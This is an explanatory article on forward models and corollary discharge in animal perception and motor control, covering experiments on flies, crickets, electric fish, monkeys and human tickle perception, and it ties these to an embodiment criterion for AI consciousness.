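# Forward models as markers of embodiment in perception and motor control

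## What a forward model is

A forward model predicts a system's next state, or its next sensory input, from the system's current state and output. The system may be an animal reaching for food, a robot turning a wheel or a program steering a figure through a simulation. Forward models are also called "output-input models" or "transition models". Neuroscientists use them to explain how animals tell the effects of their own movements from other events in the world, and how they control their limbs even though sensory feedback is delayed and noisy. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper on whether AI systems could be conscious, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) based their criterion of embodiment on forward models.

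### The moving sensor

The input to an eye or camera on a moving body changes both when something in the world moves and when the body moves. When people shift their gaze, for example, the image sweeps across the retina, yet they see the room as still. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) begin *A History of Corollary Discharge* with this example and point out that sensory receptors cannot distinguish the two kinds of change, so the central nervous system has to. Butlin and colleagues add the case of passive movement, such as riding a train, in which the input changes just as it does in active movement but the system has sent no command.

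A system's output is what it sends out to act on its surroundings, and its input is what reaches it through its sensors. In an animal or a robot, the most important output is the motor command, the signal that the nervous system or controller sends to move the body. Input caused by the system's own actions is called reafference, and input caused by outside events is called exafference. When you turn your head, the window's motion across your view is reafference. If a bird flies past the window, its motion adds exafference. The two usually arrive mixed in one signal.

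A nervous system can use its own motor commands to help separate the sensations its movements cause from those caused by the outside world. An efference copy is a copy of a motor command that goes to other parts of the nervous system. The German researchers Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed it in 1950. In the same year, the American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry coined a broader term, corollary discharge, which covers any internal signal that is derived from movement commands and informs sensory processing. Researchers use these terms loosely. Fukutomi and Carlson reserve "efference copy" for a signal that subtracts the expected input, so in their usage the copy already contains a prediction. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) explains that many researchers now prefer the broader term because the signals can start at many levels of the motor system,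 can end at many levels of the sensory system, and need not be literal copies.

The copy of a command is different from the prediction made from it. A copy of the command "turn right by 10 degrees" contains no information about the room. The forward model works out what a 10-degree turn does to the image and so produces the expected view.

### The model in symbols

Two equations are enough:

x' = f(x, u)

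y' = g(x')

Here x is the present state, meaning everything about the body and its surroundings that the prediction requires, such as the angles and speeds of an arm's joints. The system's output is u, and the rule f takes x and u and gives the predicted next state, x'. The second rule, g, describes the sensors by turning a state into the input it would produce, and y' is that predicted input.

Many authors mean only the first equation. Miall and Wolpert, in *Forward models for physiological motor control*, define a forward model as a representation of the motor system that uses its current state and the motor command to predict the next state. Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, draw both parts in a single loop. An efference copy enters a "forward dynamic model", which estimates the state of the limb; a "forward output model" converts the estimate into expected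 sensation and allows for the delay in the nerves; and the loop subtracts this expectation from the reafference that actually arrives. (An artificial network may well skip the intermediate state and map present input and command straight to the next input. It still counts, since the command goes in and a prediction comes out.)

Suppose a motor turns a camera in a room where nothing else moves. The state consists of the camera's angle c and the bearing b of a lamp, both in degrees, with right as positive. The camera starts at c = 0 with the lamp straight ahead at b = 0, and the controller commands a turn of 10 degrees to the right, so u = 10. The rule f adds the command to the camera's angle and leaves the lamp's bearing unchanged, which gives c' = 10 and b' = 0. The rule g subtracts the camera's angle from the lamp's bearing to give the lamp's position in the image, y' = 0 − 10 = −10, so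 the lamp should appear 10 degrees left of centre. The same subtraction applies to everything else in the room, so the whole image should shift 10 degrees left.

The prediction error is the difference between the image the camera then delivers and the predicted one. If the lamp appears at −10, the error is zero and the shift was all reafference. If a cat was sitting under the lamp before the turn and appears at −7 afterward, the error is +3 at the cat and zero everywhere else, because the cat walked 3 degrees to the right during the turn. The raw image alone would be misleading, since it shows the cat moving 7 degrees to the left.

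A knock to the tripod produces a different pattern of errors. The controller sent no command, so the model predicts no change, but every part of the image shifts by the same amount. Because rooms rarely rotate, this uniform error suggests that the cause is the camera rather than the room. A weak motor that turns only 8 degrees on a command of 10 also produces a uniform error, of +2 degrees.

The example is simple partly because the camera turns about its own lens, which shifts near and far things equally in the image. If the camera slid sideways, near things would shift more, and g would need the distance of every object in view. The sensor map for a walking animal is therefore much harder to compute than one subtraction.

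A system can also compensate for its own movement without a forward model. A sensor on the motor shaft could measure how far the camera has turned, and software could correct the image by that angle afterwards. Animals have comparable sensors in their muscles, joints and inner ears. An animal may therefore cope well with its own movement without predicting anything, which is why Fukutomi and Carlson emphasize experiments in which the motor command is still sent but the body cannot carry it out.

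### Learning from prediction error

Nobody has to write f and g by hand. The system makes a prediction, acts, and a moment later receives the right answer from the world, so every movement is a free lesson. Jordan and Jacobs, in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, express the aim as a quantity to minimise: the squared difference between the actual and the predicted output, summed over time. Wolpert and Kawato (1998), in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control*, give a rule that moves a model towards that aim. For a single model it comes to this:

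change in w = ε × (sensitivity of the prediction to w) × (actual − predicted)

where w is any adjustable number in the model and ε is a small constant that sets the speed of learning.

The rule can correct the model for the weak motor. Let k be the model's estimate of how far the camera turns for each degree commanded. It starts at 1, but the true value is 0.8. When the command is 10 degrees, the model predicts that the lamp will appear at −10. It appears at −8, so the error is +2. Raising k by 1 would move the predicted position 10 degrees to the left, so the sensitivity is −10. With ε at 0.005, the change in k is 0.005 × (−10) × 2 = −0.1, and k drops to 0.9. When the camera repeats the turn from the same starting point, the error is 1 and k drops to 0.85. The error halves with each repetition, and k approaches 0.8.

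The error that reveals the cat also drives the learning, so a model that changed a great deal after each surprise would learn something false from one passing animal. A small ε limits this by spreading the learning over many turns. Cats wander left about as often as right, so their effects on k roughly cancel, while the weak motor falls short in the same direction every time and its effect accumulates. However, a small ε also makes the model slow to adjust when the body itself changes. Wolpert and Kawato stress that the dynamics of the motor system change throughout life and from one situation to the next (an arm holding a full can has different dynamics from an empty-handed one), so the models must remain adaptable. The error has the same two roles in the speech circuits that Whitford and Ford describe. A mismatch between the expected and actual sound of one's voice marks the sound as not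 one's own and also updates the model.

### Inverse models run the other way

A forward model predicts what will happen if the system sends a given command. An inverse model takes a desired result and returns the command that should produce it. If the goal is to put the lamp 10 degrees left of centre, the camera's inverse model returns a command of 10 degrees to the right. In symbols, u = h(x, x*), where x* is the desired state. (Wolpert and Kawato use g for this function.) Inverse models are natural controllers because they produce commands, which a forward model does not do by itself.

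Inverse models are also harder to learn than forward models. A learner can correct a forward model by comparing its prediction with what actually happens, but has no correct command with which to compare an inverse model's output. As Wolpert and Kawato remark, a system that already had the correct command would not need the model. When an arm misses a cup by two centimetres, for example, the learner sees the error as a distance but needs to know the error in muscle activation.

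One could record random commands with their results and train a network to map results back to commands. This direct method can fail when several commands lead to the same place. A hand can often reach a point with the elbow up or down, and a network that averages the two solutions produces a posture that misses the point. Wolpert and Kawato name two methods that cope with such redundancy. One is feedback-error learning, in which a crude feedback controller turns the movement error into a corrective command that trains the inverse model.

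The other method, distal supervised learning, uses a forward model to train the controller. Jordan and Jacobs first train the forward model, then trace the error in the result backwards through it to find how the command should have differed, and adjust the controller accordingly. They applied a version of this to a cart that has to balance a pole, with a forward model that predicted how soon the pole would fall or the cart would reach the end of its track. The only information the learner received was that a failure had occurred, and 18 of 20 simulated runs ended with a controller that kept the pole up.

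The difference between forward and inverse models matters for embodiment because skilled movement alone is weak evidence of it. A machine could move gracefully using a good inverse model without ever predicting how its movements will affect its sensory input.

### Prediction without action, and signals without prediction

Many systems predict their next input without being forward models. PredNet, a network that Butlin and colleagues discuss in connection with another theory of consciousness, learns to predict the next frame of a video. They note that success at this seems to require some representation of the objects in a scene and their spatial relations. But this kind of video prediction uses only earlier frames, without the motor command u as an input. Given footage from the motorised camera, such a network could predict how a turn already under way would continue, because the last few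 frames show the movement, but it could not predict the start of a turn from a still image, when only the command indicates what will happen next.

A forward model can be hard to distinguish from a predictor that ignores the action. In Jordan and Jacobs's system, the action depended on the state, so it added no information that the state did not already contain. The model could have treated the action input arbitrarily and still predicted well. If the camera always turns right by 10 degrees when the lamp is in the centre, a predictor can learn that a central lamp will soon be on the left and ignore the command. It will look like a forward model until the controller issues a different command for a central lamp. Jordan and Jacobs found that training tended to give the action a sensible weight anyway, and they encouraged this with a faster learning rate on that path (0.9, against 0.3 for the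 state). A more general check is to vary the command while keeping the state the same and see whether the prediction changes, because an arrow from the action into the model in a diagram does not show that the model uses the action.

The opposite case is a signal that depends on the command but predicts almost nothing. A male cricket sings at over 100 decibels, close to its own ears. Fukutomi and Carlson recount how James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig traced the cricket's protection to an identified neuron that inhibits the auditory neurons in time with the wing strokes. The auditory neurons still respond to the song, but less than they do to equally loud sound when the cricket is at rest. This inhibitory signal is a corollary discharge by any definition. It carries the timing of the wing movement and reduces the auditory response, but it need not describe how the song will sound.

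The motorised camera could also blank its image during each turn. This would remove the sweep across the picture, but it would also hide the cat. That may be worthwhile for brief disturbances. Fukutomi and Carlson argue that when an action has long and complicated effects on the senses, complete inhibition would leave the animal insensitive for too long, and subtracting a detailed expectation works better.

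Researchers can use recordings to distinguish the two arrangements to some extent. Whitford and Ford report that, across species, an animal's auditory response weakens while it vocalises, but not when experimenters distort the sound it hears back. A simple mute would weaken the response to both sounds. The difference suggests that the signal carries information about the expected sound as well as the fact that the animal has vocalised.

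### The claim about embodiment

A forward model is a model of how a system's outputs affect its later inputs. Butlin and colleagues count a system as embodied when it has learned or been given such a model, the model captures at least some systematic effects, and the system relies on it to perceive or to control its movements. Using the model only to plan, by predicting the results of possible actions and choosing among them, is not enough. AlphaGo planned its Go moves with a model of the same general form, and they class it as an agent without a body.

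## How animals separate their own effects from events in the world

### Subtracting the expected input

An animal with a forward model of its own movements can isolate events in the world by subtraction. It predicts the reafference from a copy of the motor command, subtracts that prediction from the total input, and treats the remainder as exafference. If s is the total input, r the part that the movement caused, e the part that the world caused and p the predicted reafference, then

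s = r + e

s − p = e + (r − p)

The remainder equals e only if the prediction is exact. Any error in the forward model also ends up in the remainder, where it looks like an event in the world.

Suppose the motorised camera again turns 10 degrees to the right, and the cat's image shifts 13 degrees left. Subtracting the predicted shift of 10 degrees leaves 3, so the cat has walked 3 degrees to the left. With the weak motor, the lamp's image shifts only 8 degrees left and the cat's shifts 11, but the uncorrected model still predicts 10. After the subtraction, the stationary lamp appears to have moved 2 degrees to the right, and the cat appears to have walked 1 degree to the left instead of 3.

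When movement is passive, as with the knock to the tripod, the controller has sent no command, so the model predicts no shift and the whole shift stays in the remainder. A commanded turn that produced the same shift would leave no remainder.

Some animals separate their own effects from outside events at the sense organ itself. The dogfish, a small shark, senses the flow of water with hair cells along its body, and nerve fibres from its brain can inhibit those cells. Fukutomi and Carlson describe recordings in which these fibres fired whenever the fish swam but stayed silent when the experimenter moved it, so the inhibition is tied to the fish's own swimming rather than to motion in general.

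A change in sensory processing during movement does not prove that a motor command caused it. In the crayfish, certain neurons in the optic nerve respond to moving objects when the eye is still and stop responding when the eye moves. They also stopped responding when experimenters moved the eye themselves. Because there was no motor command in that case, sensory feedback from the moving eye must have silenced the neurons, and the same feedback could explain what happens when the crayfish moves its own eye. To test whether the command itself has an effect, an experimenter has to keep the command and remove the movement, either by paralysing the muscles or by cutting the nerves to them. If sensory processing still changes after the command, the change must have come from inside the nervous system.

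### The experiments of 1950

In the first half of the twentieth century, physiologists tended to explain behaviour as reflex responses to stimuli. In *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle"), von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950) instead started from the action and asked how it affects the senses. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* summarises their scheme as one in which efference copies filter the raw sensory input, and what remains goes to higher centres as a sign of external events.

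A well-known case concerns a fly in a drum with vertical black and white stripes. When the drum rotates, the fly turns with it. This reflex, the optomotor response, keeps the fly's view steady. When the drum is still and the fly turns on its own, the stripes also sweep across its eyes. If the fly could not tell the two kinds of motion apart, the reflex would pull it back to where it started, but flies can turn freely.

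Perhaps the fly simply stops seeing motion while it turns. To test this, von Holst and Mittelstaedt twisted the fly's head through 180 degrees about the long axis of the body, which reversed the horizontal direction of everything it saw. A fly that saw no motion during its turns would have gone on turning normally, whichever way up its head was. Instead, as soon as the fly started to move in either direction, it circled without stopping. The result ruled out a complete shutdown of vision during turns. (Fukutomi and Carlson's review calls the animal a blowfly, but Heisenberg and Wolf, whose own fly experiments come up below, identify it as *Eristalis*, a hoverfly.)

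Von Holst and Mittelstaedt explained the circling with an efference copy. When a normal fly turns left, the stripes sweep to the right, and the copy cancels this expected motion before it can trigger the reflex. When the fly with the twisted head turns left, the stripes appear to sweep to the left. The copy still has the sign that suits a normal head, so it adds to the motion, and the reflex turns the fly further left.

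Sperry saw the same circling in a swellfish after he rotated one of its eyes by 180 degrees and covered the other with foil. He then looked for the parts of the nervous system that the circling depended on. Removing the balance organs, the forebrain, the cerebellum or the inferior lobes made no difference, but removing the part of the optic tectum (the main visual area of a fish's brain) that received input from the rotated eye stopped the circling. These results ruled out the balance organs as the cause and suggested that the circling depended on vision. Sperry concluded that visual signals and corollary discharges meet in the tectum. His operation could not confirm that corollary discharges reach the tectum, because it also removed the visual input from the rotated eye.

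### An explanation without a copy

The twisted-head experiment ruled out the idea that the fly is blind to visual motion during its own turns, but it did not establish that the fly predicts anything. According to Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, Mittelstaedt himself pointed out in 1951 that the behaviour requires neither an efference copy nor sensory feedback from the muscles. It would also occur if the fly's urge to turn were simply added to an ordinary stabilising reflex.

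A little algebra shows why. Let u be the speed at which the fly sets out to turn, v the speed at which it actually turns, and K the strength of the reflex. Turning at speed v makes the view slip by at −v, and the reflex responds with a turn of −Kv. So

v = u − Kv, which gives v = u / (1 + K)

If K is 4 and the fly sets out to turn at 50 degrees per second, it turns at 10. The reflex slows the fly down without pinning it in place, and a stronger urge to turn will produce a faster turn. Twisting the head reverses the sign of the slip, so the equation becomes

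v = u + Kv

When K is 4, any turn now triggers a further turn four times as large, so the fly turns faster and faster until its legs reach their limit. The equations produce this circling without including a copy of the motor command.

An efference copy would cancel the expected slip, letting the normal fly turn at the full 50 degrees per second instead of 10. Distinguishing the two schemes therefore requires measuring how strongly the reflex acts during a voluntary turn, but in 1950 nobody could measure optomotor responses that precisely in a stationary animal. Heisenberg and Wolf say that researchers dropped the question once the theoretical problem seemed solved.

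A more general objection comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices that hold a quantity at a chosen value, such as thermostats and autopilots. In *The Reafference Principle and Control Theory*, Powers (2010) argues that von Holst nearly invented a feedback controller but misplaced one connection. In von Holst's diagram, one branch of the command goes to the muscles, while the other is compared with the returning sensory signal, and the difference goes to higher centres. Powers moves the connection to the muscles so that this difference drives them instead. The command then specifies the sensory input that the animal is to bring about, and the difference is the remaining error.

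Powers was a lifelong advocate of explaining behaviour this way, but his version accounts well for one of von Holst's own observations. Fish can hold themselves upright, on their side or nose down. If something knocks a fish out of an unusual posture, its reflexes return it to that posture rather than the normal one. A controller with an adjustable target does the same without a forward model. The problem with the redrawn diagram is that it subtracts a signal representing the input the animal wants, whereas a forward model predicts the input the animal will get. Experiments can distinguish the two accounts when these inputs differ, as they do in the electric fish described below.

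### Fruit flies that steer their own view

Heisenberg and Wolf later studied flies with better instruments. They glued a fruit fly to a torque meter, which measures the twisting force the fly produces when it tries to turn but cannot. Fruit flies often turn abruptly in flight, and on the meter these turns appear as "torque spikes", bursts of force that last about half a second. In the usual set-up, the force also drove a motor that rotated the surrounding panorama, so the fly could control what it saw. One spike moved the panorama by roughly 30 degrees.

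During a spike, the fly ignored motion of the panorama in the direction its own turn would produce. When the experimenters moved the panorama the opposite way, the fly turned quickly and vigorously. A fly blind to motion during the spike would have ignored both directions, and under Mittelstaedt's model, which simply adds an urge and a reflex, it would have responded to both. Heisenberg and Wolf therefore attributed the effect to an efference copy that suppresses motion in one direction only. Kim, Fenk and colleagues (2016) give this idea a physical basis in *Direction-specific silencing of the Drosophila gaze stabilization system*. They had already found that one identified neuron in the optomotor system receives silencing input during rapid flight turns, and then recorded from nine neurons in the same system, three sensitive mainly to horizontal motion and six to vertical.

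This signal depends on the direction of the fly's turn, but this doesn't establish whether it also specifies how fast the view should move. Experimenters need to test several speeds to find out, because at a single speed, suppressing the response to all leftward motion would have the same effect as subtracting the exact leftward motion the turn is about to cause.

*Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster* (Heisenberg and Wolf, 1988) describes an early playback test. In a playback test, an experimenter records the input an animal receives while its actions affect that input, then replays the recording while its actions have no effect. Ten flies first steered a panorama while a motor added a slow back-and-forth swing that repeated every 10 seconds. A computer stored every movement of the panorama. The same flies then saw those movements again with their steering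 disconnected.

During playback, the flies' average response to the disturbance was 50 per cent smaller with one visual pattern and 65 per cent smaller with another, although the motion was the same both times. A simple reflex machine would have responded equally to both. The instrument's records showed that flies sometimes drifted close to the limit of the force they can exert, which would shrink the response a little, but Heisenberg and Wolf calculated that this could account for no more than 5 per cent. The flies took less than 100 milliseconds to distinguish movements they had caused from those they had not, and a displacement of as little as 0.1 degrees against the expected direction made them turn.

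House flies seem to work differently. In comparable experiments, their responses to motion they could not influence were enough to explain how they steered when they were in control, and researchers found no sign that they distinguish reafference from exafference. They appear to fly well using only the simple feedback loop that Mittelstaedt described in 1951.

In the 1970s, Nobuo Suga and colleagues compared a bat's neural response to its own call with its response to a recording of the call at the same intensity. The auditory nerve responded equally to both, but a bundle of fibres further along, on the way to the midbrain, responded less to the bat's own call. The brain was therefore reducing its response to the call somewhere after the auditory nerve. Fukutomi and Carlson note that these recordings could not show whether a corollary discharge or the sensation of calling caused the reduction.

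Playback experiments also cannot show whether an animal has predicted its sensory input. A difference in response to live and replayed input shows only that the animal's own activity affects how it processes the input. For example, a bat whose hearing became slightly less sensitive to all sounds whenever it called would respond less to its own call than to a recording, even if it made no prediction about the call.

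### A timed gate in the singing cricket

A nervous system can protect itself from the sensory effects of its own actions with a gate or a subtraction. A gate reduces all input for as long as the action lasts, while a subtraction removes only the input that the nervous system predicts. Suppose a cricket's own song contributes 100 units to the input of its auditory neurons and a rival's song contributes 5. A gate that lets through 30 per cent leaves 30 units when the rival is silent and 31.5 when it sings, so the rival is barely noticeable. An exact subtraction leaves 0 and 5, so the rival stands out clearly. However, a gate requires only a signal of when the cricket is singing.

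The cricket's gate is the best understood, because researchers have traced it to a single type of cell. Male field crickets sing by rubbing their raised forewings together, in short groups of pulses called chirps. In *Corollary Discharge Inhibition of Ascending Auditory Neurons in the Stridulating Cricket*, Poulet and Hedwig triggered the song by injecting a drug into the brain, because crickets rarely sing with electrodes inside them. They recorded from two neurons that carry sound information to the brain, AN1 and AN2. AN1 responds best to the pitch of the song, 4.5 kilohertz, while AN2 responds best to higher frequencies and probably helps flying crickets detect bats.

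The experiment used three groups of crickets. The first sang normally. The second were missing one forewing and made the singing movements silently, so the researchers could play them chosen sounds. In the third, the researchers had cut the nerves, so the isolated nervous system produced the song's motor pattern without movement, sound or feedback from the wings.

In six one-winged crickets, AN1's average response to an imitation of cricket song at 100 decibels fell from about five spikes between chirps, at a peak rate of 337 per second, to one or two during the silent chirps, at 97 per second. AN2's response to a 12.5-kilohertz sound fell from about 15 spikes to three. Small inhibitory dips in the neurons' voltage accompanied the chirps. In four out of five recordings from each neuron, the dips were still present in the isolated nervous system, where they averaged 2.2 millivolts in AN1.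 With no movement or sound to cause it, the inhibition must have come from the motor network that generates the song.

Three years later Poulet and Hedwig (2006), in *The cellular basis of a corollary discharge*, identified the neuron responsible. It runs through several segments of the cricket's nervous system and inhibits both the auditory neurons and the endings of the nerve cells that supply them. It takes its input from the region that contains the wing motor neurons, but it does not help produce the song. When the researchers activated it, the auditory neurons fell quiet, and when they inactivated it during singing, the inhibition disappeared. The cell is therefore both sufficient and necessary for the effect, which is much stronger evidence than a recording alone could provide.

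Loud sound leaves AN1 less sensitive for a while afterwards. In resting crickets, an imitation of the male's own song cut AN1's response to quieter test sounds from 5.6 spikes to 4.4, a drop of 21 per cent. By damping AN1 during each chirp, the gate keeps the cricket's hearing sensitive for the gaps between chirps, when a rival or a predator may be audible.

The inhibition of AN1 matches the timing of the cricket's song, since it is strongest at the point in the wing stroke when the song would excite AN1 most. But it weakens the response to 12.5 kilohertz as well as to the pitch of the song, and it also occurs during silent wing strokes. Poulet and Hedwig did not report that it adjusts to a changed song. Schöneich and Hedwig (2015), in *Corollary discharge inhibition of wind-sensitive cercal giant interneurons*, found that singing also inhibits neurons that respond to air currents at the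 cricket's rear. That inhibition arrives as the wings open, too early to come from the neuron that protects hearing, which fires as they close, so crickets seem to have separately timed signals for sound and air currents.

### A learned negative image in electric fish

Mormyrids are African freshwater fish that produce brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. One set of receptors detects the pulses of other fish, a second detects how nearby objects distort the fish's own pulse, and a third detects the faint, slow electric fields that worms and insects give off. The fish's own pulse interferes with detecting other fish and prey, but the fish needs it to sense its surroundings.

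The same motor command therefore has different effects in the three pathways. In the communication pathway, it triggers a gate like the cricket's, in which a brief inhibition reaches the first relay in the brain just before the sensory spike and blocks it. In the pathway for sensing objects, the command instead boosts the response between 6 and 11 milliseconds after the command begins. Neither method would suit the third pathway, which the fish uses to hunt. Each pulse disturbs the receptors for weak fields for about 100 milliseconds, with a complicated series of rises and falls, and a gate that stayed shut that long would block the signals from prey too.

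In 1981, Curtis Bell worked out how an electric fish separates the effects of its own pulses from events in the world. He paralysed the fish with curare, which also silenced its electric organ. The fish kept sending commands to the organ, and Bell recorded them with an electrode beside the tail, so he knew when it would have produced a pulse. He could then supply an artificial pulse, or leave it out, and observe how neurons in the electrosensory lobe responded.

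At first the command alone had no effect on these neurons. Bell then delivered an artificial pulse after every command, and the neuron that Fukutomi and Carlson use as their example responded with a pause followed by a burst of spikes. Over several minutes of pairing, this response shrank markedly. When Bell stopped the pulses, the neuron responded to the command alone with roughly the inverse of its original response, firing more where the pulse had caused a pause and pausing where the pulse had caused a burst. As the commands continued without a pulse, the inverted response faded.

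The inverted response is the "negative image" that von Holst and Mittelstaedt's theory requires. While the artificial pulse was present, the negative image cancelled it, so neither was visible. Withholding the pulse revealed the negative image. A response to the command alone does not prove that an animal is making a prediction, because the cricket's neurons also show a small dip when the song is silent. But a fixed gate could not produce the fish's response, which was absent before training, took its shape from whatever stimulus Bell supplied, and disappeared once it was out of date.

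The redrawn diagram that Powers favours also has difficulty here. A target signal represents an input the animal is trying to bring about. The paralysed fish had no reason to aim for the experimenter's artificial pulse, and could affect it only by issuing the command that triggered it.

Bell and his colleagues later traced the learning to particular synapses. The neurons receive sensory input from below, and signals related to the command reach them from above through thin "parallel fibres". A parallel fibre's connection to the neuron weakens when the fibre is active just before the neuron fires a certain broad type of spike, and strengthens when the fibre is active just afterwards. Many other synapses follow the opposite rule, proposed by the psychologist Donald Hebb, and strengthen when their input helps to make a neuron fire. Neuroscientists therefore call this rule "anti-Hebbian".

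The effect of such a rule is to push the neuron back towards its resting rate at every moment after the command. In simplified form,

change in p = ε × (s − p)

where s is the change in firing that the pulse would cause at a given moment, p is the amount that the learned input subtracts, and ε sets the speed of learning. Suppose the pulse adds 20 spikes per second, p starts at 0 and ε is 0.1. After one pairing p is 2 and the response has fallen to 18. After 20 pairings p is 17.6 and the response is down to 2.4. If the experimenter now withholds the pulse, s is 0 and the neuron fires at 17.6 spikes per second below its resting rate. From then on p itself shrinks by a tenth with each command. This is the rule that corrected the model of the camera's weak motor, with the neuron's leftover response serving as the prediction error.

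For this to work, the parallel fibres must supply signals spread over the whole 100 milliseconds, because a synapse can correct the response only when its fibre is active. The command signal is brief when it reaches the area where the fibres originate, but Nathaniel Sawtell and colleagues found that unipolar brush cells on the way to the fibres spread it over a range of delays.

Mormyrid fish vary the rate of their electric pulses a great deal, so a fish that had memorised only one cancelling pattern would have trouble as soon as its pulse rate changed. Dempsey, Abbott and Sawtell (2019), in *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*, showed that the learned cancellation carries over from one pulse rate to another, and built a model of the circuit that explains how it could. Such generalisation distinguishes a model of one's own effects from a recording of them.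 It also matters for the criterion of embodiment that Butlin and colleagues proposed, which requires a grasp of systematic effects.

Many animals, including mammals, have brain structures with the same layout as the electrosensory lobe. One of them is the dorsal cochlear nucleus, where sound signals first reach a mouse's brain. Fukutomi and Carlson describe an experiment in which researchers played a sound each time a mouse licked. Neurons in this structure gradually responded less to that sound but continued to respond reliably to outside sounds during licking. A gate that reduced all responses to sound during licking would have weakened both. However, the mice could feel themselves licking, so their brains may have learned to cancel the sound using touch and the sense of movement, without using the motor command.

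### Monkeys that move their eyes and heads

An electric fish's command to its electric organ has only one result, a discharge, whereas a monkey can move its eyes in different directions and over different distances. A useful prediction of the sensory effects of an eye movement must therefore vary with the command.

Recordings from the parietal cortex of macaques show that their brains use information about an eye movement before it begins. Each neuron in the recorded area responds to objects in one part of the visual field, its receptive field, and normally starts to fire about 70 milliseconds after something appears there. Experimenters put a spot of light where a neuron's receptive field would be after an eye movement. The neuron started firing 80 milliseconds before the movement began, whereas a response to the light entering its receptive field would have started 70 milliseconds after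 the movement. Feedback from the eye cannot arrive before the eye has moved, and a signal indicating only that the eye was moving could not pick out the right spot of light. The neuron must therefore have had information about the direction and size of the coming movement.

Marc Sommer and Robert Wurtz found one route for that information. It runs from the superior colliculus, a midbrain centre that controls eye movements, through the thalamus to an area of the frontal cortex where receptive fields shift in the same way. Neurons along this route carry the direction and size of the next movement. When Sommer and Wurtz blocked the signal in the thalamus, the shift in the frontal cortex weakened, and monkeys did worse at a task in which they had to allow for one eye movement to aim the next. This is good evidence for prediction from a command, though the experiments did not test whether the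 monkeys had learned to make that prediction.

The sense of balance provides evidence of learning. The organs in the inner ear respond to head motion in the same way whether a monkey turns its own head or someone else turns it. At the next stage, in the vestibular nuclei of the brainstem, some neurons still signal passive motion but no longer signal active motion reliably. Jefferson Roy and Kathleen Cullen proposed that these neurons are inhibited only if the neck moves as the brain predicted, which requires comparing the predicted movement with signals from sensors in the neck. Their tests did not support the more obvious explanation, that the command to the neck muscles inhibits the neurons directly.

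Jessica Brooks and Cullen then looked for where the comparison might happen by recording from the rostral fastigial nucleus, deep in the cerebellum. While the monkeys moved, one group of neurons there responded to unexpected motion of the head and another to unexpected motion of the body. The signal no longer included motion that the monkeys had produced in the normal way.

In 2015 Brooks, Jerome Carriot and Cullen put a load on monkeys' head movements, so that a familiar command no longer moved the head as usual. A gate controlled by the command would have treated the loaded movement like any other. A forward model that had not yet adjusted to the load would predict the wrong motion, just as the camera's model did with the weak motor, and the neurons should respond to the difference between the predicted and actual motion. Fukutomi and Carlson report that the load did alter the neurons'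 responses, which then changed gradually from trial to trial as the monkeys learned to move against the load.

### Learned models and timed gates

The cases fall into a rough order according to what the internal signal specifies and whether it has proved able to learn.

| Case | What the signal specifies | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Cricket, hearing during song | When the song will be loudest | Not shown |
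| Electric fish, communication | When the fish's own pulse will arrive | Not shown |
| Fruit fly, vision during rapid turns | Direction of the expected image motion | Not shown |
| Monkey, vision during eye movements | Direction and size of the movement | Not tested in these experiments |
| Electric fish, hunting | Course of the expected input over about 100 milliseconds | Acquired in minutes, and carries over to other pulse rates |
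| Monkey, balance during head movements | Expected motion of the head | Adjusts gradually to a load |

Only the hunting pathway of the electric fish and the balance system of the monkey provide direct evidence of a learned forward model. The cricket's neuron and the fish's communication pathway are timed gates. The fruit fly's signal is harder to classify, because a gate that blocks motion in one direction would explain it about as well as a prediction would.

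The two strong cases, the fish and the monkey, have opposite weaknesses. Paralysis isolates the command in the fish, but the command is all or nothing, so an experimenter cannot vary it while holding everything else constant to test whether the prediction changes too. Monkeys issue many different commands, but a monkey that turns its head also feels its neck move. If Roy and Cullen are right, its brain needs that feedback to cancel the sensory signal the motion produces, so the prediction and the feedback work together and are hard to measure separately.

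## Human perception of self-caused sensations

Most people cannot tickle themselves. A stroke of one's own finger across the palm feels weaker than an identical stroke from another person. This is an example of sensory attenuation, a weaker perception of, or neural response to, a self-caused stimulus. A forward model would explain it if the brain predicts the touch from the motor command and uses the prediction to reduce the sensation. But the touch might also feel weaker because movement dulls the sense of touch in general, or because a person who is moving pays less attention to the skin. Attenuation alone is therefore weak evidence of prediction. Experiments that change how the touch relates to the movement and check whether the attenuation changes too provide better evidence.

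### How researchers measure attenuation

The simplest method is to ask people how strong or ticklish a touch feels. In force matching, a motor presses on a person's finger, and the person then tries to reproduce the force. People will press too hard if self-applied pressure feels weak to them. In force discrimination, the person feels a test tap of fixed strength, then a comparison tap whose strength varies between trials, and judges which was stronger. The perceived strength of the test tap is the comparison strength at which the person chooses each tap equally often. If a self-made tap of 2 newtons (roughly the weight of a large apple) feels equal to an outside tap of 1.8 newtons, the attenuation is 10 per cent.

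### Touch that arrives late or from the wrong direction

In *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Chris Frith and Daniel Wolpert (1999) had people move one robot with their left hand while a second robot copied the movement and stroked their right palm. People rated these strokes as less intense and less tickly than strokes the second robot made by itself. The researchers then delayed the copied movement by a fraction of a second or rotated its direction. The longer the delay or the larger the rotation, the more the touch tickled.

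The left hand was moving in all these conditions, so movement alone cannot explain the difference. A forward model can explain it, because a late or rotated stroke no longer matches the prediction. However, ticklishness ratings are an indirect measure, and a mistimed stroke may feel more ticklish simply because it is surprising.

The timing at which self-generated touch is attenuated can change with experience. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019) repeatedly exposed people to the same delay between a movement of one hand and the resulting touch on the other. The delayed touch came to feel weaker, while an immediate touch lost some of its attenuation. Both changes grew with the number of trials, and people who showed more of one showed more of the other. A forward model that learns from prediction error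 would adjust in this way. A fixed rule that weakens any touch arriving just after a movement could explain the effect of delay, but not these changes.

### Why people press too hard

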